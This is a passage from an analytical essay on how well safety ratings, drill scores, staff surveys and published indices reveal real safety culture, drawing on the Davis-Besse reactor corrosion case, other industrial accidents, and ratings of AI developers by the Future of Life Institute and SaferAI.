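The comparisons in the last section show how often a certificate goes with fewer accidents, but they don't explain how a firm with excellent marks can also have a serious hazard. Official investigators often can, because they have the power to demand internal records and question staff. One of their best-documented cases is Davis-Besse, an American nuclear plant that received only favourable ratings while acid ate through the lid of its reactor. Those ratings included scores for emergency drills, and a good score is much harder to earn than a record that a drill took place.

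### How a nuclear regulator scores drills

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges plants partly by performance indicators, figures that the plants report every quarter. It rates each indicator green, white, yellow or red, and green means that the plant needs no extra oversight. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency designed its indicators for drills.

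The main one, Drill/Exercise Performance, covers three things that staff must do early in an emergency: classify how serious it is, notify the authorities outside the plant, and recommend measures to protect the public. The score is the percentage of these actions over the previous eight quarters that were both timely and accurate. Plants must include real emergencies as well as drills, according to *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency Following a Retraction* (2019) by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body. A score below 90 per cent is white and one below 70 per cent is yellow. There is no red band, because the NRC thought inspectors should judge performance that bad.

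The NRC estimated that a plant with one reactor would have about 60 scored actions a year, or 120 over the two-year period. Such a plant can fail 12 of the 120 and stay green. The data the NRC used to set the threshold contained 51 failures in 1,410 actions, and at that rate the plant would fail only about four.

Those data were rough, because the NRC took them from inspection reports on exercises between 1994 and 1997 and counted an action as successful if the inspectors had not reported a problem. To allow for normal variation, it took the square root of the average success rate, which gave 9.7 percentage points. It conceded that this method might not be rigorous. The usual formula gives about 1.7 points for 120 independent actions, so a plant can do much worse than chance would explain and still be rated green.

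Scores are not perfectly comparable between plants either. NEI (2018) pointed out that a plant whose notification form has an extra entry must check that entry for accuracy. A plant with a more detailed form therefore has more ways to fail.

A plant can raise its score by holding more drills. A plant that has failed 14 of 120 actions scores 88 per cent, which is rated white. Thirty more actions without a mistake would raise its score to 91 per cent. Some people at the NRC worried that this would make the score less meaningful, and the agency discussed limiting the number of actions that count. It decided against a limit because the extra drills give staff practice, which the NRC wants. This is a rare case of a regulator foreseeing how firms would respond to an indicator and choosing one that prompts a useful response.

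The NRC was more worried about coaching. A plant could rehearse one small team several times, score only the final drill and use the same team every year. So the agency added another indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill or a real event in the previous eight quarters. It turns white below 80 per cent and yellow below 60. The NRC had no past data for setting these thresholds, and some inspectors thought 80 per cent too generous to mean much.

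Every year, NRC inspectors also check the accuracy of the figures that plants report. Under an NRC (2026) procedure, they watch the full exercise that each plant holds every two years and the discussion afterwards, and they review how the plant deals with the weaknesses it found. Under NRC (2026) guidance on exercise scenarios, plants normally may not put participants in position before the exercise.

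If both indicators are green, an outsider can conclude that most key staff have practised recently and that those who were scored usually made the first decisions correctly. That is valuable, but the score leaves out damage control, the protection of workers and the quality of procedures. It also does not measure how likely an emergency is, so a plant could score well and still be careless about preventing accidents.

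The NRC considered and rejected several simpler measures. One was whether a plant had carried out its emergency training, but completing the training doesn't ensure that people perform well. Another was the share of a drill's objectives that staff met, but plants chose their own objectives and judged success differently. An AI developer's promise to hold a yearly drill likewise doesn't ensure that staff will perform well, and a developer that reports a "successful" drill may have chosen its own objectives and its own standard for success.

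### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

In its *Annual Assessment Letter* (2001), the NRC told the managers of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that every inspection finding and performance indicator was green, so the drill scores were green too. For the following year, the NRC planned only baseline inspections, the minimum every plant receives.

Nine months later, in early March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, and the acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which wasn't designed for this purpose, was holding back the pressure in the reactor.

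Nobody was hurt, so this was a near miss rather than an accident. But GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, describes it as the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If the lining had given way and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

One of the green indicators measured leakage of cooling water. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains why it gave no warning. The indicator stayed green as long as leakage was below half the legal limit, or 0.5 gallons a minute at Davis-Besse for leaks of unknown origin. Such leakage was normally below 0.1 gallons a minute. It reached 0.8 before the indicator came into use, mainly because of a change to pipework, and then stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 from May 1999 until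 February 2002. Tests had shown that boric acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year at leak rates too low to measure directly.

The indicator failed here because the NRC had based its threshold on the legal limit, not on how much leakage could damage the vessel. Reporting the figure as a colour also hid the increase. An engineer who saw leakage at two or three times its usual level for more than two years might have asked why, but the published rating was the same as for a plant with hardly any leakage.

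There were many other signs inside the plant. Boric acid clogged the air coolers in the reactor building so badly that staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and 11 more times by February 2002. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but by May 1999 staff were replacing them every other day. The filters contained rust, so steel was corroding somewhere in the building. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, installed portable air filters to catch the particles but didn't find their source.

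During refuelling at Davis-Besse in spring 2000, workers found an estimated 15 gallons of red-brown boric acid on the reactor lid. They began to clean it off, but someone removed the equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge. The plant's staff reinstalled the lid on schedule with some of the acid still on it. The company's quality auditors then praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the lid was thoroughly clean. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the lid, the cleaning work or the videotapes. An outsider who checked whether the plant audited its safety work would have found that it did, and that the audit was favourable.

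The NRC also lost information by condensing it. In 2001, its inspectors used a list of short summaries to choose which of the plant's problems to investigate. The entry for the reactor lid mentioned boric acid leaking from some holes, but not the acid's colour or quantity, and the inspectors didn't choose that problem. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 had discussed matters related to the leak. The NRC included only two entries from them in its performance record, and both were favourable to the plant.

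The good ratings made the cavity harder to find. GAO concluded that the NRC inspected less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. Its regional staff concentrated on plants with known problems and spent much less time in meetings on plants like Davis-Besse. A favourable indicator can therefore mislead people even if nobody games it, because they look less closely. Any regulator that plans to inspect highly rated AI developers less often would face the same risk.

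Investigators found facts inside the company that were better evidence of its priorities than any of the indicators. Davis-Besse's engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent in real terms between 1991 and 2001, and its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123. The company had also spent about ten years putting off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. However, the NRC task force didn't examine the effects of the cuts in detail. It would help to know how many other plants made similar cuts without damaging a reactor.

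The NRC had never presented its indicators as complete. It expected a few serious events to occur with little or no warning from them. When it tested the indicators on 17 reactors that its managers had already rated, the indicators generally distinguished the best from the worst but were less useful for those in between, including Davis-Besse, which the managers had rated average.

### What the NRC changed about safety culture

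In 1998, the NRC's commissioners decided to infer the quality of a plant's management from the plant's performance instead of assessing it directly. GAO found that neither the inspections nor the indicators directly assessed safety culture, so the NRC didn't know how far safety culture had declined at Davis-Besse.

The NRC examined safety culture before letting the plant restart in March 2004. FirstEnergy had to assess its own safety culture and correct what it found, and the NRC inspected the results. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17 per cent of workers still thought that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues. The NRC allowed the restart on condition that the plant's safety culture was independently assessed every year for five years.

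The NRC changed less at other plants in those first two years. The task force made 51 recommendations, and NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two. But according to GAO, none of the 51 called for a way to assess safety culture. The NRC did tell its inspectors to review all of a plant's condition reports, look for trends and go back five years to find recurring problems.

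GAO considered this too indirect, because inspectors would see only the results of management's commitment to safety and might not notice a decline until the plant clearly broke the rules. It noted that regulators in several other countries, including Finland and Canada, assessed safety culture at nuclear plants or reviewed the plants' own assessments. NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft did not give a balanced account of NRC's actions. The agency also rejected GAO's recommendation to develop more ways of spotting problems early, but later revised its oversight process to give safety culture more explicit attention.

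In 2003, NRC officials discussed possible indicators of safety culture with the agency's outside advisers. The indicators included how often the same problem recurs, how quickly a plant fixes it and how many temporary modifications the plant makes. These look promising because they are by-products of daily work. Davis-Besse, with its repeated cleaning and portable air filters, would probably have scored badly on them. But it is easy to think of indicators that would have caught a known problem, so these would need testing on plants whose condition the testers don't know.

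The NRC is changing its oversight again. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes new rules for deciding which shortcomings deserve attention, intended to focus on the most significant issues and reduce the burden on plants. This is reasonable, since a plant can produce several hundred problem reports a month and inspectors can't follow up all of them. But every sign of the leak at Davis-Besse looked minor on its own, so it would be sensible to keep counting minor problems that recur.

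### Texas City and Ali Enterprises

After a fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker examined safety at the company. The panel found that personal-injury rates were a poor indicator of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

An organisation with a low injury rate can still have a major accident, because minor injuries and major accidents have different causes. Suppose that a refinery has 20 injuries a year, mostly falls and cuts, and brings them down to 10 by enforcing the use of handrails and gloves. If it also postpones maintenance on a pressure valve, that won't affect the injury rate until the valve fails, which may take many years. The injury figures are therefore poor evidence about the risk of an explosion, even if they are accurate and useful for preventing falls.

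AI developers could make the same mistake. A company might halve the number of offensive answers its chatbot gives and present this as progress on safety. Users would benefit, but the figure would hardly help anyone judge whether the model could assist an attack on a power grid.

Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, received a certificate for its working conditions shortly before a fire in 2012 killed hundreds of people there. Fire safety is an essential part of working conditions, so the certificate concerned the right subject, but it wasn't good evidence that the factory was safe.

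When an accident happens years after an audit, the auditor can argue that conditions have become worse since then. That is harder to believe here, because a building's exits and alarms seldom change much in a short time. The auditors probably either overlooked serious hazards or saw the factory on its best behaviour. (It takes only a moment to unlock an emergency exit before a visitor arrives.)

These cases call for different remedies. BP needed to measure something other than injuries, such as overdue maintenance on critical equipment, because more accurate injury figures would not have helped it judge the risk of an explosion. At Ali Enterprises, unannounced visits by auditors whom the factory neither chose nor paid might have helped, judging by the experiment with polluting plants in Gujarat.

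### What such cases can and can't prove

Davis-Besse had only green ratings but was not in a safe condition. This one case is enough to show that green ratings are not sufficient evidence of safety. The investigation also shows how the ratings failed, so other regulators can check whether their own thresholds come from legal limits or whether they neglect firms with good scores.

But we can't learn from this case how often such ratings mislead. Investigators chose Davis-Besse because of the cavity, just as others chose Texas City, Ali Enterprises and the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in flight in 2006 despite having a safety case. Researchers call this selecting on the outcome. Firms that have good indicators and no accident rarely get an investigation, so we don't know how many of them are safe and how many have been lucky.

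An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that investigators study ten serious accidents and find that nine happened at plants with the top rating. This sounds like a damning result, but it depends on how many plants have that rating:

| | 950 of 1,000 plants have the top rating | 500 of 1,000 plants have the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at top-rated plants | 9 in 950 (0.9 per cent) | 9 in 500 (1.8 per cent) |
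| Accidents at other plants | 1 in 50 (2 per cent) | 1 in 500 (0.2 per cent) |

Suppose ten of 1,000 plants have an accident, and nine of those ten have the top rating. If 950 of the 1,000 plants have the top rating, top-rated plants are about half as likely as the others to have an accident, so the rating is useful. If only 500 have it, top-rated plants are nine times as likely to have one. The ten accident reports could be identical in both cases.

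American reactors are much closer to the first case. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the highest performance category. The NRC set many of its green thresholds so that about 95 per cent of plants would meet them. If the ratings were assigned at random, about 19 in 20 accidents would still happen at top-rated reactors.

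Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The NRC task force concluded that someone could have found the corrosion by connecting three facts: the continuing leak, the rust in the filters, and the large deposits on the lid, which FirstEnergy had blamed on another leak without good evidence. The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew most of this by spring 2000, but they also knew thousands of other facts about the plant and didn't know that these three were the important ones. Other plants may have had leaks and clogged filters that turned out to be harmless, and no task force would have written about them.

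Some of the evidence is less open to this objection. The rust-coloured deposits are visible in photographs from 2000, and FirstEnergy had taught its staff that this colour was a sign of corroding steel. The auditors praised the cleaning before anyone knew about the cavity, and doing so without looking at the lid was a mistake whatever happened afterwards.

To find out how often good ratings mislead, investigators would have to examine highly rated plants that have had no accident, perhaps chosen at random, as thoroughly as they examined Davis-Besse. The NRC did part of this after 2002, when it required more extensive examinations of reactor lids at other plants, although these could reveal only one kind of hazard. There are only about ten leading AI developers, so assessors could examine every company's release decisions and unresolved safety problems, then compare their findings with the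 companies' published scores.

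## What staff surveys add

Staff at Davis-Besse knew about the shrinking engineering budget and the half-cleaned reactor lid long before investigators did. Outsiders who can't demand internal records can learn some of what staff know by asking them. The usual tool is a questionnaire on safety climate, meaning how much priority staff think safety gets.

### From individual answers to a group score

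In most climate questionnaires, people rate how strongly they agree with statements. Some are favourable, such as "safety comes before production", and others are unfavourable, such as one in *Work safety climate. Comparison of selected occupational groups* about superiors who "turn a blind eye" to unsafe work that meets the deadline. The Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire, which researchers gave to care workers for *Teamwork and Safety Climate in Homecare*, has 50 statements rated on a four-point scale. Three of its seven parts are about management and four are about the team.

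Researchers reverse the scores for unfavourable statements, average each person's answers and then average the group. But a group average can describe nobody in the group. If half of a team answers 2 on a seven-point scale and half answers 6, the average is 4, the same as in a team where everyone answers 4. So researchers first check how far people agree:

agreement = 1 − *s*²/*σ*²

Here *s*² is the variance of the group's answers and *σ*² is the variance that random answers would have, which is 4 on a seven-point scale. A team whose answers have a variance of 1 scores 0.75, while the team split between 2 and 6 scores zero. The usual minimum score is 0.70.

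Many groups do not reach this level of agreement. In a 2026 study of work teams, *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action*, 38.8 per cent of teams fell below 0.70 for agreement on safety climate. The researchers kept those teams in the main analysis and found much the same pattern when they left them out. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* surveyed 33 organisations and found average agreement of 0.93 on safety climate but only 0.57 on production pressure, yet still averaged the answers within each organisation for both measures.

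Low agreement among staff can be useful to know about. If an AI developer's safety researchers answer 3 when asked whether managers listen to bad news, and its product staff answer 6, an outsider learns more from those two figures than from the company average.

### How well climate scores predict injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of 90 studies. Group safety climate had a correlation of 0.51 with safe behaviour, such as following procedures and helping colleagues work safely. In many of the studies, however, the same people rated both the climate and their own behaviour, so a cheerful respondent would raise both scores. Accidents and injuries are a harder test, and their correlation with group safety climate was −0.39 across six studies. This was still stronger than for any other factor the paper examined, including personality.

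Researchers had often compared safety climate surveys with injuries that happened before them. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated these studies from those that counted later injuries. Organisations' climate scores correlated at −0.24 with later injuries and −0.29 with past ones. The difference is very small, but it suggests that climate and injuries affect each other. People who see a colleague get hurt probably think less of their employer's commitment to safety.

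A high score may therefore partly reflect good luck. At an AI developer that has never had a serious incident, staff have had no shock to lower their opinion of its safety. They may be right to be satisfied, but staff at a careless company that has not yet had a serious incident would have had no such shock either.

A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If scores and injury rates both follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two organisations has about a 58 per cent chance of having fewer injuries later. An above-average score is about 1.4 times as likely at an organisation with a below-average injury rate as at one with an above-average rate. Climate scores may be better evidence of culture than this suggests, because injuries depend partly on chance and many are never reported. Beus and colleagues cite a US audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses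 go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment. An organisation whose workers are afraid to report injuries could therefore have a poor safety climate but few recorded injuries.

The results also varied widely between studies. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with later injuries could lie between −0.65 and 0.18 depending on the setting, and it was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. An outsider should probably give little weight to a two-year-old survey of an AI developer.

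Higher staff ratings of management's commitment to safety went with fewer later injuries (a correlation of −0.30), and this was fairly consistent across studies. Higher ratings of safety procedures went with slightly more injuries (0.19), but that result comes from only four sets of data and may be due to chance. Still, someone who can ask AI staff only three questions should probably ask about management's commitment to safety rather than the safety framework.

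Questions about how dangerous the work is can distort a survey's safety score. Beus and colleagues argue that such questions measure the danger of the job itself, since firefighting, for example, is dangerous however good the employer is. An AI survey that asked "Are you worried about the models your company is building?" would have the same defect, because a careful developer of very capable models might employ the most worried staff in the industry.

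### Surveys at American nuclear plants

Falls and cuts are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, as BP's experience at Texas City showed. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is more relevant because it compares staff surveys with the operating records of 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those in the United States. In summer 2010, the survey's organisers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Forty-eight per cent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The final score used responses to 60 statements.

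These are some of the correlations between a site's average score and its record, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant:

| Measure | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
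| Industrial accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall score was compared with 11 such measures over the two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, although the measures overlap. Sites where staff gave better answers tended to run better. But with only 63 sites, the true correlation with shutdowns in 2010 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.57 to −0.13. The 2010 figures include events from before the survey, and those events may have influenced the answers. The 2011 figures are a fairer test of prediction, but a site with long-standing problems could have had both a low score in 2010 and a bad year in 2011.

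The least useful questions were about the staff themselves. On statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", the average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and the scores were barely related to most of the performance measures. Nearly everyone at an AI developer would presumably also claim to take safety seriously.

A survey needs many respondents from each organisation to distinguish one organisation from another. Morrow and colleagues' statistics imply that only about 6 per cent of the variation in individuals' overall scores was between sites, and the rest was between people at the same site. To get a reasonably stable average (a reliability of 0.70), a survey would need about 40 randomly chosen respondents per site for the overall score and about 100 for willingness to raise concerns. If AI developers differ as little as nuclear plants do, twenty volunteers from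 each would be too few to compare them.

Surveys also lack an accepted score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, as Morrow and colleagues point out. Some questionnaires miss differences that researchers are confident exist. At a plant described in *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a special safety-culture scale failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed.

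### The EU's signs of a healthy risk culture

The EU already mentions staff surveys in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The final text gives seven examples of signs that they have one, which call for different kinds of evidence:

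| Main evidence | Signs in the code |
|---|---|
| Documents | Leaders clearly communicate the company's safety framework to staff. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find. |
| Staff reports | Staff can challenge decisions about risk. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework. |
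| Observed use of channels | Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports. It doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities. |
| Documents and staff reports | Incentives and independence discourage staff who assess risks from taking excessive risks. |

This list is much better than a count of published policies. The survey and the use of channels are direct evidence of whether staff know about, trust and use a whistleblowing policy. But the seven signs are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a developer could point to just a few announcements and a policy on its website. The European Commission also doesn't specify who should run the survey, how many staff must answer or what result would be good enough.

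The number of reports made through a reporting channel is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to them. Forty reports in a year could mean that staff trust the channel or that the company has many problems, and no reports could mean that there was nothing to report or that staff were afraid to use it. It would help to know how many reports led to a change and how long that took.

Staff can feel safe speaking up and still expect nothing to happen. *Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports that 71.5 per cent of staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.8 per cent believed their organisation would act on concerns about patient safety. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven felt safe but didn't expect action. The code's example survey covers comfort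 and awareness but not whether staff expect action, so an AI developer that copied it would miss these people.

### An outside survey of AI developers

AIWI has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. AIWI asks them what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. The main part takes about five minutes, and an optional second part takes about ten. AIWI says it will publish a report.

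AIWI has to make sure that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It uses four checks:

1. The route by which a person reached the survey gives a first indication of whether they are an employee.
2. AIWI looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete and move through the survey.
3. Some questions concern trivial details that only an insider would know.
4. Afterwards, AIWI removes responses with contradictions that suggest bad faith.

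These checks should keep out most casual impostors, but they can't stop a real employee from giving false answers to help or hurt the company. AIWI also says it doesn't use cookies or record IP addresses, which protects respondents but makes it harder to detect someone answering twice. It promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on survey completion. These statements may refer to different kinds of data, but an employee worried about exposure would want to know exactly what AIWI keeps.

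AIWI has decided not to compare or rank the companies, so it tells respondents that making their employer look better or worse won't help or hurt the company. This removes one reason to exaggerate, but it also means that an investor can't use the results to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI may be unable to check whether staff at the same company agree. The results could still be useful as a base rate. If they show that staff across the industry distrust their internal channels, that would be a reason to start with a lower estimate for any one developer before looking at its policies.

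The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains companies' own answers to questions such as whether their whistleblowing policy allows anonymous reports and what limits there are on who can use it. A company's lawyers are well placed to answer these. One company, for example, explained that contractors can't use some channels, such as talking to a current human-resources representative. But an official answer can't show whether engineers trust the anonymous line, and a company that knew its staff didn't trust it would be unlikely to say so.

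### Who answers, and how frankly

AIWI relies on volunteers, whereas the nuclear survey went to a random sample. Relying on volunteers can greatly distort the results. For example, 200 of a developer's 1,000 staff might distrust its reporting channels. If 30 per cent of those 200 answer and 10 per cent of the others do, 43 per cent of respondents will distrust the channels. If the distrustful staff are afraid and only 5 per cent of them answer, the figure falls to 11 per cent. The true figure is 20 per cent in both cases, and readers could not tell from the results whether they were too high or too low.

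Staff in small teams have reason to fear being identified, because a respondent who gives their employer, job and years of service may be the only person who fits. Randomised response can help. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 60 per cent answer "yes" to "Have you kept quiet about a safety problem?", about 50 points of that come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20 per cent. A "yes" doesn't show that the person who gave it kept quiet. The estimate is much less precise, however, so the method suits a survey of a thousand people better than one of forty.

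AI staff also have money at stake. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write that OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce these terms. Even without such terms, an employee who holds shares may not want a bad survey result to lower their value, and anonymity doesn't remove that motive. (A shareholder also has a reason to want managers to hear about serious dangers early, so a confidential survey might get franker answers than a public one.)

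Loyalty could also make staff less critical in surveys. Some people join an AI developer because they think it is more careful than its rivals, and may see criticism as helping those rivals. Those who lose faith may leave, so a survey of current staff would miss them. Including people who left in the past year would help, although some of them will have grievances unrelated to safety.

### When the score matters

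If customers or regulators reward a high climate score, managers can raise it without making anyone safer. They might run the survey just after a popular decision, or remind staff that the company's valuation depends on the result. Everything in the earlier models of gaming applies here, and the problem is harder because changing a questionnaire answer takes no effort.

The NHS staff survey offers some reassurance that published results can still be informative. Results are public for each organisation and differ widely. *Fear and Futility* (National Guardian's Office, 2023) reports that about one in five respondents didn't feel safe to speak up even at the highest-scoring organisations, and as many as one in two didn't at some others. Nationally, the share who felt safe raising clinical concerns was 71.5 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, and Patient Safety Learning puts it at 71.1 per cent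 in 2025. The figure would probably have risen if managers had learned to inflate the answers, though worsening conditions could have hidden the effect. NHS staff also don't own shares in their hospitals, so they lack a financial motive to inflate their answers that staff at AI developers may have.

An independent body could prevent the crudest manipulation by drawing a random sample from the full staff list, choosing the date and the questions, keeping the individual answers and publishing the response rate. As with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, it matters that the company neither chooses nor directly pays this body. Employees could still answer in ways that protect the value of their shares, so it seems wise to ask about events as well as opinions. Loyalty is less likely to skew answers to "Has your team delayed a release in the past year because of a safety concern?" than answers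 to "Does your company put safety first?", and an assessor can compare the answers about delays with release records.

Another option is to give each company's results only to its board and a regulator, and publish an average for the industry. Investors would lose a convenient way to compare companies, but staff would have less reason to protect their company's public image. When a survey covers only a few companies, the benefit probably outweighs the loss.

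### Open letters and resignations

Some employees speak publicly without being surveyed. A few weeks after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. Such people may know a great deal, but they are self-selected, and an outsider can't tell from a dozen signatures what thousands of their colleagues think.

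Large companies will produce some public critics whatever their culture. Suppose 200 people leave each of two developers in a year, and each leaver has a 1 per cent chance of publicly criticising safety at the better developer and a 3 per cent chance at the worse one. The chance of at least one public critic is then 87 per cent at the better developer and 99.8 per cent at the worse one, so having at least one critic is only weak evidence of the worse culture, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. Having no critics at all would be much more informative, but only if leavers were free to speak. According to a forum post that AIWI cites, OpenAI's non-disparagement terms had bound more than 500 former employees.

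How specific and checkable a claim is should count for more than how many people make it. According to AIWI, one former employee's refusal to sign exposed OpenAI's exit terms. This was good evidence of how the company treated people who left, because others could read the agreements.

Public complaints may also point to earlier private ones. According to US Securities and Exchange Commission data cited in *Call on AI Companies*, three quarters of its whistleblower award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation. When an AI researcher resigns with a public warning, an assessor with access to the company can ask whether the researcher raised the problem internally, who dealt with it and what they decided.

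## Ratings of AI developers built from public documents

AIWI chose not to rank the companies whose staff it surveys, but other organisations rank AI developers, mainly using what the companies publish about themselves. Each rating combines dozens of easily observed indicators into a number or letter, which investors and journalists are likely to read as a measure of how careful a company is.

### How the Future of Life Institute arrives at a grade

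The best-known rating is probably Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies, in four steps:

1. The institute chooses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety means preparation for extreme risks, such as losing control of a very capable AI.
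2. Its staff collect evidence on each indicator. Most of it comes from the companies' own documents, and the rest from benchmark results, news reports and outside assessments. The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine answered.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence. Each grades only the domains that he or she knows well, and gives a company one letter for the whole domain.
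4. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French developer Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. The letters can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the winter and summer editions, and this took its grade in the main table from C+ to C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. (Another passage in the summer edition still gives OpenAI a C+.)

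The institute doesn't fix how much each indicator counts within a domain. Suppose a company has an excellent whistleblowing policy but has treated several whistleblowers badly. An expert who gives more weight to the policy might give the company a B, and one who gives more weight to the record might give it a D. The average is a C, the same as for a company that both experts consider mediocre. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell these cases apart. They also can't tell whether a company's score changed slightly because the company changed or because the panel did, since the panel lost two members and gained one between the two editions.

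The plain average across domains also produces weights that perhaps nobody intended. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the overall score if the experts weighted every indicator in a domain equally. On the same assumption, the indicator closest to safety culture, which covers whether staff feel able to report concerns and what happened to those who did, would make up about 4 per cent. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing record whether a company signed a statement or took part in a voluntary scheme, and one of those five is the institute's own survey. Together, the five would make up about 8 per cent, twice as much as the safety culture indicator.

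The institute acknowledges that its focus on observable, documentable practices may undervalue safety culture. It also says that it can't verify what companies claim, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful, and that it finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

Leaving the weights to experts has the advantage that they can mark down a company whose conduct contradicts its documents. For example, they considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but lowered its grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Someone ticking boxes on a list of policies would have missed this. The institute itself concludes that, at several companies, stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", even though many of its own indicators are stated commitments.

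### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rely much less on discretion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, how it reduces them, and how it governs the whole process.

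Each criterion has a checklist and a scale running from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0, one that addresses it moderately gets 50, and one that covers it in substantial detail gets 75. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher proposed the scores for the governance criteria, another proposed the scores for the other three groups of criteria, and two more then checked all of them for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see the basis for each one.

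The overall scores run from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The scores are low, but SaferAI took its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. A company that matched the highest-rated company on each criterion would score only 54 per cent. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing frameworks than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

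Stelling and colleagues take each framework at face value and check whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A developer could define a clear danger threshold, set it so high that no model would reach it before release, and still score well. They acknowledge that their method may underrate companies that do more than they publish and overrate those that don't keep their promises.

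SaferAI's later ratings also exclude a company's documents other than its framework. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25 per cent on "speak-up culture" because OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise to protect staff from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in the policy itself. xAI scored 75 per cent because its framework does include the promise, although the Future of Life Institute's experts later gave xAI an F for governance. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents. It narrowed the scope partly because companies that publish a lot would otherwise have an advantage. That reason is sensible, but a company's rating now depends on which document its commitments appear in.

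On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best answer came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The leading companies may have something to learn from the others, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that a company further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out. If so, strong wording is easiest for companies with less capable models, which aren't necessarily the companies that care most about safety.

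### A staff survey and a safety drill

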